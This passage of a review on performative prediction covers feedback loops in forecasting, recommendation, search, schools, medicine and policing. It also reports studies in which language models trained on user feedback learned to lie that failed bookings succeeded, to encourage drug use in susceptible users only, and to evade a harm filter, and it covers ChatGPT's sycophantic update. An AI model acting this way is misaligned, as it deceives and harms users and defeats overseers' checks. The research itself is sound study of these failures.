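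Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts. Hudson let the training gradient pass through the decision-maker's choice so that the forecaster could learn to manipulate it. Without competition, the forecaster became the most accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

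In a second experiment, Hudson started with a forecaster that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum scoring against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as much as removing the gradient through the decision-maker's choice did. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced it faster and ended with higher accuracy. Hudson suggests that the disagreement helps because the more accurate forecaster gains when the decision-maker takes the action on which its rival is wrong. Both experiments deliberately included an incentive to manipulate, so they test the remedy but don't show how often ordinary training would need it.

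## Experiments on which training methods learn to change their labels

Testing whether a training method will learn unaided to change its labels requires a task with two ways to lower the loss, answering well or making later labels easier to predict. The two ways must lead to visibly different answers. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed two such tasks in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* and called them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on a single piece of code. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent.

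### Two small tests

In the supervised test, the learner forecasts two numbers at every step. Both vary randomly around zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the second forecast is above 0.5, the first number stops varying on the next step. Raising the second forecast from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its expected squared error, so it lowers the total error if the first number's variance is greater than 0.25. A learner that only fits its labels should keep both forecasts near zero.

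The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Reward | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next step's reward by one point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, which should make it defect every time. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test because it is giving up current reward for a higher reward later.

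Ordinary training methods, namely gradient descent on the supervised task and a basic policy gradient method on the game, almost never produced learners that accepted a loss to get easier data. This fits the earlier derivation, in which a gradient that treats the current data as fixed leaves out the benefit of changing them.

### Selection by an outer loop

Developers usually train several models and keep the best. Population-based training automates this by running many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked learners by their loss or reward on the last step before the copying. They left the loss and the reward formula unchanged, but large populations often failed both tests.

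Some invented numbers for the supervised test show why. Suppose both targets have a variance of 1 when their noise is on. A learner that forecasts zero for both has an expected loss of 2 at every step. A learner that happens to forecast 0.6 for the second target instead has an expected loss of 2.36 on the first step and 1.36 after that. Gradient descent keeps pulling the 0.6 back towards zero, because the noise at each step is already on or off and a lower forecast would fit better. But if the learners are ranked while that forecast is still above 0.5, this learner ranks higher, and its parameters overwrite those of a learner that forecast zero.

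Each learner optimizes only for the current step, but the ranking compares learners on data that each has altered. A learner can therefore rank higher by making its own data easier to predict as readily as by learning to predict better.

Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain a useful outlier. They were also more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying. Population-based training is an unusually direct outer loop because it copies the parameters. Most automatic tuning adjusts only settings such as the learning rate, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer tries five learning rates and keeps the best.

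Learners cooperated even when the copying happened after every step, so that the ranking used only one reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the ranking favours cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so its reward comes from the better row of the table. As a check, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximises total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

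The correlation can mislead even a learner with no outer loop. In its simplest form, Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action. If the previous move were cooperation as often as defection, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning settled into cooperating most of the time, and the pattern persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

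Those runs started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, and in their first state the learner had just cooperated. Without these starting conditions, the learner always came to defect. The result shows that a method designed to ignore the future can still act as if it took the future into account, though not that this is common. A bank forecaster could make a similar mistake if depositors react a month late, because it would credit the current forecast for calm that the previous one produced.

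### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner accepts worse performance now to make later data less noisy, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Because the outer loop ranks learners against one another, the sacrifice helps a rival.

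In both unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, and in the Q-learning experiment it kept every learner from cooperating most of the time. It worked less well with ten learners and copying after every step, and learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in that setting.

The next experiment is a larger simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click, and the service uses that prediction to choose the top article. Seeing an article at the top always increases that user type's interest in similar articles. It also changes how often users of that type return, depending on how much the article interests them. Predictions can therefore improve because the network has learned about its users, because the users have changed, or because the hard-to-predict users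 have left.

The simulation is designed to make recommendations change users, so even learners without an outer loop received data they had altered. The experiment therefore measures the added effect of selection. When population-based training ranked 20 learners by accuracy every ten steps, accuracy rose faster than without it, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because among learners that were more than 60% accurate, those under population-based training had shifted their users more than ordinary learners of the same accuracy. At low accuracy, learners under population-based training had shifted their users less than ordinary learners had.

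Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift here, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think the method is unsuitable because the copies become different over time, so each swap gives a learner users whose interests differ from those of its previous users. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be a problem for a real forecaster because depositors in one region can read what a system told depositors in another.

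### A forecaster that ignores its influence

Avoiding steering doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a simulation by Stuart Armstrong, an oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, and its prediction affects the outcome. The oracle does not account for this effect and publishes the average of all the outcomes it has seen. Two predictions, −2 and 4, equal the average outcome they cause, but outcomes vary much more when the oracle predicts 4.

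Armstrong ran the simulation 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each. In 69.3% of the runs the oracle settled at 4, where its expected squared error was 16. In the rest it hit the lower limit and stayed at −5, where the error was 9. A prediction of −2 would have had an error of 1. The error would have been 0.25 at −2.5, which is slightly wrong on average but has no random variation.

The oracle couldn't stay at −2 because the average outcome there moves twice as far as the prediction, so a prediction slightly above −2 drifts up and one slightly below drifts down. About 70% of the possible starting points lie above −2, which roughly accounts for the split between runs. The oracle's error was also lower while it was still learning than after it had settled.

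Armstrong compared this with an oracle that spends its first 1,000 steps trying a list of answers and then keeps the one with the lowest average error. Its trials measure the effect of each answer, so it can choose answers for their effect. With the 11 whole numbers to choose from, it picked −2 or −3 about equally often, each with an error of 1. With 101 answers, it chose 2.5, where Armstrong had planted a narrow flaw to represent an answer that scores perfectly by hacking the set-up or tricking a person. The finer search found the flaw because 2.5 was on its list. The simulation illustrates the danger of a wider search but does not measure how often real systems contain such flaws.

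### Fine-tuning on answers that worked

The distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning is less clear for language models, because developers can fine-tune a model on its own best-received answers. This fine-tuning uses an ordinary supervised loss, and minimizing it raises the probability of each word in the example. Whether training selects answers for their effects depends on how the developer chose the examples.

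Suppose a bank fails 90% of the time after a system answers "will fail" and 30% of the time after it answers "will survive". The system starts by answering "will fail" for a random 10% of such banks, and after each round of training it gives each answer as often as that answer appeared in the training examples. If the developer trains on the recorded outcome for every bank, the share of "will fail" answers rises to 36% in the next round and eventually settles at 75%, where it matches the failure rate.

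Now suppose the developer keeps only the answers that came true. "Will fail" passes this filter 90% of the time and "will survive" 70%, so each round multiplies the odds of "will fail" by 9/7. The share of "will fail" answers reaches 58% after ten rounds and 94% after twenty, and continues towards 100%. Both procedures use the same loss, but the filter compares the outcomes that followed each answer. Filtering approaches the performative optimum, while the first procedure ends at the stable point from the earlier example.

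El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a filter of this sort on two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. Each reader was another language model with its own character description. El and Zou fine-tuned the writer on the version that most readers preferred and discarded the other. GPT-4o then checked new outputs for several kinds of harmful content:

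| Outputs flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 0.98% | 1.24% |

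Nine of the ten rates rose. The rate of disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell, even though readers preferred the new posts. Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about five pitches in a test set of 1,024, and readers chose the trained model's pitches only 50.08% of the time, so their preferences can hardly explain the rise. Some of the headline figures in the paper's abstract are also harder to interpret than they look, because they pair a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another.

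A separate check compared sales pitches from the original Llama with pitches from the trained version that had also learned to predict the readers' comments. People preferred the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the persuasive gain carried over to real people, at least for sales.

The models were selected for their effect on whoever supplied the label, but the simulated readers had fixed characters, so a post could not change what they would want next time.

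### Chatbots trained on user feedback

A year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had found much larger effects with reinforcement learning in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on conversations with simulated users who rated its replies. Each round of training made the replies in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and those in the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. The updated model then had new conversations for the next round.

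Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting the model helps a user book a trip, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In a therapy setting it learned to encourage drug use and theft when the user wanted encouragement.

Most of these results show a model exploiting a flaw in how users rate replies. The closest parallel to a bank run is a setting in which the user hasn't decided whether to do something harmful, such as gambling for the first time. The model's advice affects that decision, and users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained model left out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Its answers thus changed what users did, which in turn changed the ratings that served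 as labels. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful acts to improve ratings in this way.

The model could also learn whom to manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful replies, it learned to give such replies to them and behave properly with the others. The first experiment described the susceptible users as gullible, which might have been too strong a hint. In a follow-up, the only difference between the groups was their favourite colour, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

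In early experiments, Williams and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations instead of reinforcement learning. They report similar results, though training was slower and less reliable. A developer who avoids reinforcement learning but fine-tunes on popular answers is therefore still selecting for whatever behavior earns high ratings.

Mixing standard safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when they were up to 75% of it. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter caught less reliably. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, especially when only 2% of users were susceptible.

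*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with real users of Meta's chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model on a million past messages to predict whether a user would react with a heart, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, they sampled four answers and updated the chatbot on the selected one, so this form of reinforcement learning also amounts to fine-tuning on selected answers.

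The researchers randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Only about 100 in 100,000 messages initially received a heart, so the largest increase was about 28 more per 100,000. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message made no sense.

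The reward model learned an association from old labels, and no training update used a live user's reaction to a new answer. The model may therefore have learned to say goodbye because goodbyes occur in situations where people give hearts, even if they don't cause more hearts. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the goodbyes from that of more cheerful replies, which could account for the increase in hearts. The live comparison did measure how each version affected users. A company that releases whichever version wins such a comparison adds an outer loop that selects for influence on users, even if the training within each version doesn't.

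Researchers who rely on simulated users can misjudge the size of these effects and perhaps their direction. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models' conversations with people and with simulated users. The models were more sycophantic than the people, and flattery by either side tended to increase flattery by the other. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the models, and when their flattery increased, the model's decreased at the next turn.

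Flattery may also come from sources other than feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study found it in models trained only to predict text, although the result didn't replicate on OpenAI's base models. Comparing the same model before and after feedback training, as Williams and colleagues did, therefore gives better evidence of that training's effect than finding that a finished chatbot flatters people.

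### Models trained on their own text

When a model's output becomes training text for its successor, the data can change drastically even without selection for effects. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to this in *Nature*, calling it model collapse. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) summarises the early work as showing that models trained on their predecessors' output slowly get worse and lose the rare content of the original human data.

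In the harshest version of the experiment, each model after the first trains only on data generated by the previous model. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies this case, including a simple model that learns only the probability of a yes-or-no event, with 100 samples per generation. Suppose 1% of banks fail and the first model learns the failure rate from 100 real records. There is a 37% chance that none of the records contains a failure. The model then gives failure a probability of zero and generates 100 survivals for the next model, so every later model also gives failure a probability of zero.

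Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) examined what happens if developers keep the old data and add the new output to it. The yes-or-no example shows how much this matters. Let U<sub>k</sub> be the average value of p(1 − p), the unpredictability of the event, after k generations with n new samples each. Then

$$\frac{U_k}{U_0}=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{k}\ \text{(replace)},\qquad \frac{U_k}{U_0}=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{n\,j^2}\right)\ \text{(accumulate)}$$

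With n = 100, replacing the data halves the unpredictability in 69 generations and eventually removes all of it. Accumulating the data removes at most about 1.6% on average, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total than the last and so adds a smaller error.

Under replacement, the expected squared error of each model on its own generation's data also falls, because the data become more predictable. This decline comes entirely from sampling error. A developer might mistake it for steering, but no training step compared one model's effect on the data with another's. A falling loss on data that a model has influenced is therefore poor evidence that training selected for the influence.

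Real training sets fall between these two cases, since developers collect new human text along with model-written text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) imitates this by adding a new batch of authentic text in each round while the latest model rewrites all the earlier batches. It tests Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on mathematical reasoning, logical inference and factual recall, and reports that a modified loss function reduces collapse without harming overall performance.

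These experiments leave out the people who decide which outputs to publish. If these people mostly publish answers that readers like, a later model that only predicts the next word will learn from examples selected for their effect on readers, much as El and Zou's models did.

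## Evidence from deployed systems

Outside researchers can rarely observe the whole loop from a deployed system's answers to the records used to train its next version. But they can sometimes randomise what people see, which lets them measure whether the answers change behaviour.

### Search rankings and clicks

A search engine ranks pages to answer the question of which one a user wants. If it learns from clicks, its labels can depend on its own ranking, because people tend to click whatever is at the top.

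Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect in *An engine not a camera* without help from the search companies. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each new search, it picked an arrangement at random, such as the normal page, a page with two results swapped, or a page without adverts and shopping boxes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google, from 85 people.

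Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when a browser extension moved it down one place. When the extension moved it down two places, its share of clicks was 27 percentage points lower than in its normal place. Every group had the same kinds of pages and searches, so the change in position must have caused the difference.

The result in first place received the most clicks on average, even when the extension had put it there. A developer who ranked results by raw click counts would therefore tend to keep the existing order. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable, much like the bank example, in which forecasts of 30% and 90% were both self-fulfilling. The clicks still carried some information about quality, because Google's original top result received more clicks in first place than other results did when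 they were moved there.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the experiment to estimate performative power, a measure of how far a platform can influence its users. For a search engine, this is the largest average change in clicks it could cause by switching from its current arrangement to an available alternative. Google could do much more than swap two results, so the 27-point drop is a lower limit on its performative power. On the 3.2% of pages that had a shopping box, demoting the first result by one place and showing adverts and boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66%. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion over a similar combination, in which Google demoted rival shopping services and displayed its own in prominent boxes.

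The experiment shows that the label depends on the answer, but nobody retrained a ranking system on the altered clicks, and developers have methods for correcting click data for position. The researchers had also approached the participants personally. The analysis assumes that rearranging a page doesn't affect how someone behaves in later searches. That is plausible for occasional small swaps, but users who kept finding poor results at the top might learn to scroll.

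### School dropout warnings

An accurate prediction can also have no clear effect, even when it reaches the people who are supposed to act on it. Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year the system estimated every middle-school pupil's probability of graduating from high school on time and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The department wanted the high-risk label to be self-negating, because a school that saw it could offer the pupil tutoring or counselling.

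Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, first checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The system's AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.80, which means it had an 80% chance of ranking a randomly chosen pupil who graduated above a randomly chosen pupil who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

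They then used a regression discontinuity to estimate the labels' effect. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's score and labeled the pupil high-risk if the total fell below 0.785. Pupils just above and just below that threshold were almost alike except for the label.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils compared |
|---|---|---|---|
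| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

This is weak evidence of an effect, but not evidence that there was none. The second interval includes both no effect and a very large one, since five points is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

The scores were too pessimistic. For example, white pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. Successful help could explain part of this 45-point gap, since it would lead some pupils to graduate who otherwise would not have. But the gap is far larger than the effects in the table, so most of it probably has another cause, unless schools did much more for pupils with very low scores than for those near the cutoff.

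One possible reason for a small effect is that the scores came without binding instructions. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but didn't require it. Liu and colleagues add that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Complete neglect of the system can't explain the result, because Perdomo and colleagues limited their comparison to districts that logged on at least once a year.

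The comparison also does not fully answer whether the system worked, because it covers only pupils near a threshold and compares one label with another rather than outcomes with and without the system. If a school had a fixed number of counselling hours and moved some from moderate-risk to high-risk pupils, the difference between the groups would overstate the total benefit.

Any effect on graduation would have entered the training data slowly. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders used data on pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Schools had received an earlier model's scores for some of those pupils, so these warnings may already have influenced the pupils' labels. If the warnings changed few outcomes, they also distorted the later models very little.

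### Market prices as public forecasts

Published forecasts are the closest real counterpart to the imaginary bank run, but their effects are hard to study because news that changes a forecast usually affects the event too. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) considers prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a public probability. Nechepurenko argues that a prominent price can coordinate donors, journalists and party officials, and so help cause or prevent the event.

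Nechepurenko writes the effect as ∂O/∂p, the slope of the response function, which is the change in the outcome O for a small change in the price p. He states that the argument requires an estimate of this slope, and that price movements alone are not enough.

Before Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump on June 27, 2024, the market on Polymarket, a large trading platform, reportedly gave about a 19% chance that Biden would withdraw from the presidential election. This rose to 33% during the debate and about 50% by the next day, and Biden withdrew in July. Donors who turned against him could see both the price and the debate, so it is difficult to separate the influence of the two. Nechepurenko claims only that the market became part of the information donors used to judge Biden's chances, not that it caused their alarm.

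The paper also proposes a Signal Credibility Index for predicting which price movements will influence people. It multiplies measures of how well the movement lasts, how one-sided the trading is and how widely positions are spread among traders. The price of a Trump victory rose by about 11 percentage points after the debate and again after the July 13 attempt to assassinate him. Four hours after each rise, only 2 points of the first remained, while the second had lasted in full. The index was about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt, so it predicts that the second rise would influence people much more.

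These figures are rough, because the data included no direct measure of how concentrated the positions were, and the paper's assessment of one-sidedness is qualitative. They also describe traders, while the theory is about everyone else. The price may have stayed up after the assassination attempt simply because traders thought the attempt had changed the race.

According to Nechepurenko, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) found that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed, depend on context, and are often overstated. Clinton and Huang (2025) found that the most visible platform in the 2024 election was also the least accurate. If people pay attention to a forecast because it is prominent, its errors could influence events as readily as its correct predictions.

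### Patients whose treatment hid their risk

In medicine, a label often records how a patient fared after treatment, so it depends on what doctors did as well as on how ill the patient was. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project whose researchers overlooked this at first. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home.

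One program produced human-readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma usually received. Zezulka and Genin use the same pattern in their example.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they had no way to look for similar patterns that nobody had thought of. They judged the networks too risky for patients and chose logistic regression, where they could find and change the weight on asthma.

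Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early, aggressive care explains these results too.

These labels depended on doctors' decisions, and no model's answer had influenced them. They would have become decision-dependent once hospitals acted on the model's answers. No hospital acted on the neural networks' answers, so the case contains no measured harm.

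The explanation for the pattern also rests partly on the doctors' judgement. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the same project, they thought that patients with asthma probably received more intensive care and probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner. The records alone don't show how much each contributed to the lower death rate. This matters for predicting the harm, because patients who seek help early would keep some of that advantage even if the hospital stopped giving them more intensive care.

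### When good accuracy is a bad sign

In the pneumonia case, someone noticed the strange rule before hospitals used it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that hospitals that miss such a rule cannot rely on catching it later by checking whether the model's predictions remain accurate.

In one hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients lose a treatment they needed.

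Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour, and treatment helps only those with fast-growing tumours. With some invented survival rates, the results are:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 50% | 30% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

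The model ranks patients better after deployment because the patients it predicted would die sooner now do so more often. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would count this as a success.

Using a model well can lower its measured performance. Suppose a clinic that previously treated no one starts giving a drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. The drug lowers their risk from 30% to 15%, while the risk in an equally large low-risk group stays at 10%. Heart attacks become less common, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. The clinic might then withdraw the model even though using it was preventing heart attacks.

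van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Only patients with a poor outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

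The table assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that nothing else affects their outcomes. Real models use many features, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so a real model should not be judged from the table alone. The table shows that the AUC means little unless we know how the treatment changed.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Calibration is more informative here because it measures whether events happen as often as the model predicts. If the cancer model was calibrated before deployment, it predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but the centre now sees 30%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatments or changed them only for patients whom the treatment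 didn't affect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

The theorem applies to a model that is not retrained. If the centre retrains on the new records, the model will predict 30% for fast-growing tumours and will be calibrated again. The centre will keep withholding the treatment, and the next records will match the prediction. The model is then at a stable point, and the miscalibration that was the original warning sign is gone.

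This work relies on proofs, an imaginary cancer centre and simulations, and contains no patient data. In the simulations, harmful deployments sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. That makes the problem plausible in practice but doesn't show how often it occurs. Doctors do sometimes use predictions in this way. For example, they use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

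Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen doctors or clinics and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors or clinics don't have it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other changes over the same period can distort the result. They found that the American and European medicines regulators mostly plan to monitor predictive performance, which can be misleading.

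### Patrols that find crime where they go

In predictive policing, the system's answer can determine which labels exist. Officers patrol the areas the system selects and record the crimes they come across. If the system is then trained on those records, its training data will show more crime in the places where more officers patrolled.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows whether the crime was in region A or region B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, and the only officer goes to the region it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour.

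Even when both regions have the same crime rate, the urn does not tend towards an even split, because a region that happens to get more balls also gets more patrols. If each region starts with one ball, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely, from all in A to all in B.

When the crime rates differ, the urn exaggerates the difference. If the regions have n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> balls and an officer who visits them finds a crime with probability λ<sub>A</sub> or λ<sub>B</sub>, then

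$$\frac{P(\text{next new ball is B})}{P(\text{next new ball is A})}=\frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_A}\times\frac{n_B}{n_A}$$

If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the odds that the next ball added is a B ball are always 1.1 times the ratio of B balls to A balls in the urn. B's share keeps growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%.

The theorem's "eventually" can mean a very long time. If the regions start with equal shares and the urn follows its average path, B's share reaches 60% only after its recorded crimes have multiplied by about 86, and 90% only after they have multiplied by about 31 billion. The theorem is therefore little guide to what a department would see if two regions had such similar crime rates. Feedback runs away faster when the crime rates are further apart or when the system discards old records, as the police software PredPol does.

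To test the model with more realistic numbers, Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols with data from Oakland, California. They took the number of past drug incidents in police records and a separate estimate of how often drug use occurred:

| Region | Past incidents on record | Estimated daily drug use incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
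| Randomly chosen | 7 | 2.36 |

The busiest region had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the randomly chosen one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. In the simulations, where each old ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the patrols converged on the busiest region alone, whichever region it was paired with. In proportion to estimated drug use, it should have received 57% of patrols when paired with the second region and 61% when paired with the randomly chosen one.

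Police also learn of crimes from residents, whose reports don't require a patrol. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the urn formula puts about 60% of patrols in the busiest region in the first pairing and 66% in the second. Both shares are still too high, but now by only three to five percentage points. These estimates depend on residents everywhere reporting crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

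Their correction is to ignore some of the discovered crimes. After the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball, and the new ball goes in only if the two differ in colour. Let x be A's share of the urn. The chance of adding an A ball is then xλ<sub>A</sub>(1 − x), and the chance of adding a B ball is (1 − x)λ<sub>B</sub>x. The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so the urn gains balls in proportion to the crime rates. A department that sends 90% of its patrols to one region would discard 90% of the crimes it discovers there.

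This correction changes only the data, so a department could apply it to commercial software without seeing how the software works. The researchers ran PredPol's model 300 times over a simulated year. Without the correction, the patrol shares fluctuated widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right level. The correction made them fluctuate around the right level, though still with a lot of noise. A practical drawback is that it discards the most data when patrols are most uneven.

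These results come from simulations on real data, not measurements of a police force. The simulated patrols discover crime at its true rate and don't deter any of it. Real patrols may differ on both points, and Ensign and colleagues say their correction might then fail. The urn model still shows that a runaway loop can develop without any incentive to concentrate patrols or any comparison of the results of sending them to different places. Patrols become concentrated because the model uses records of where police looked as records of where crime happened.

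### A chatbot update that flattered its users

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, comes closer than any of these cases to showing a deployed system that training had rewarded for its effect on people. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

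ChatGPT users can label an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down just after reading it, and flattery can affect that label without making the answer any better. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a more complicated account. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also changed the model's memory and used more recent data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

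OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report a test that isolated the new reward. Such a test would compare two versions of the model that differed only in whether their training used the ratings. Meta's researchers ran a similar comparison when they varied the weight on predicted heart reactions and randomly assigned users to the resulting versions. OpenAI's statements establish that it added the reward and that the updated model flattered people more. They make a causal link plausible, but they don't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings or whether the ratings alone would have caused it.

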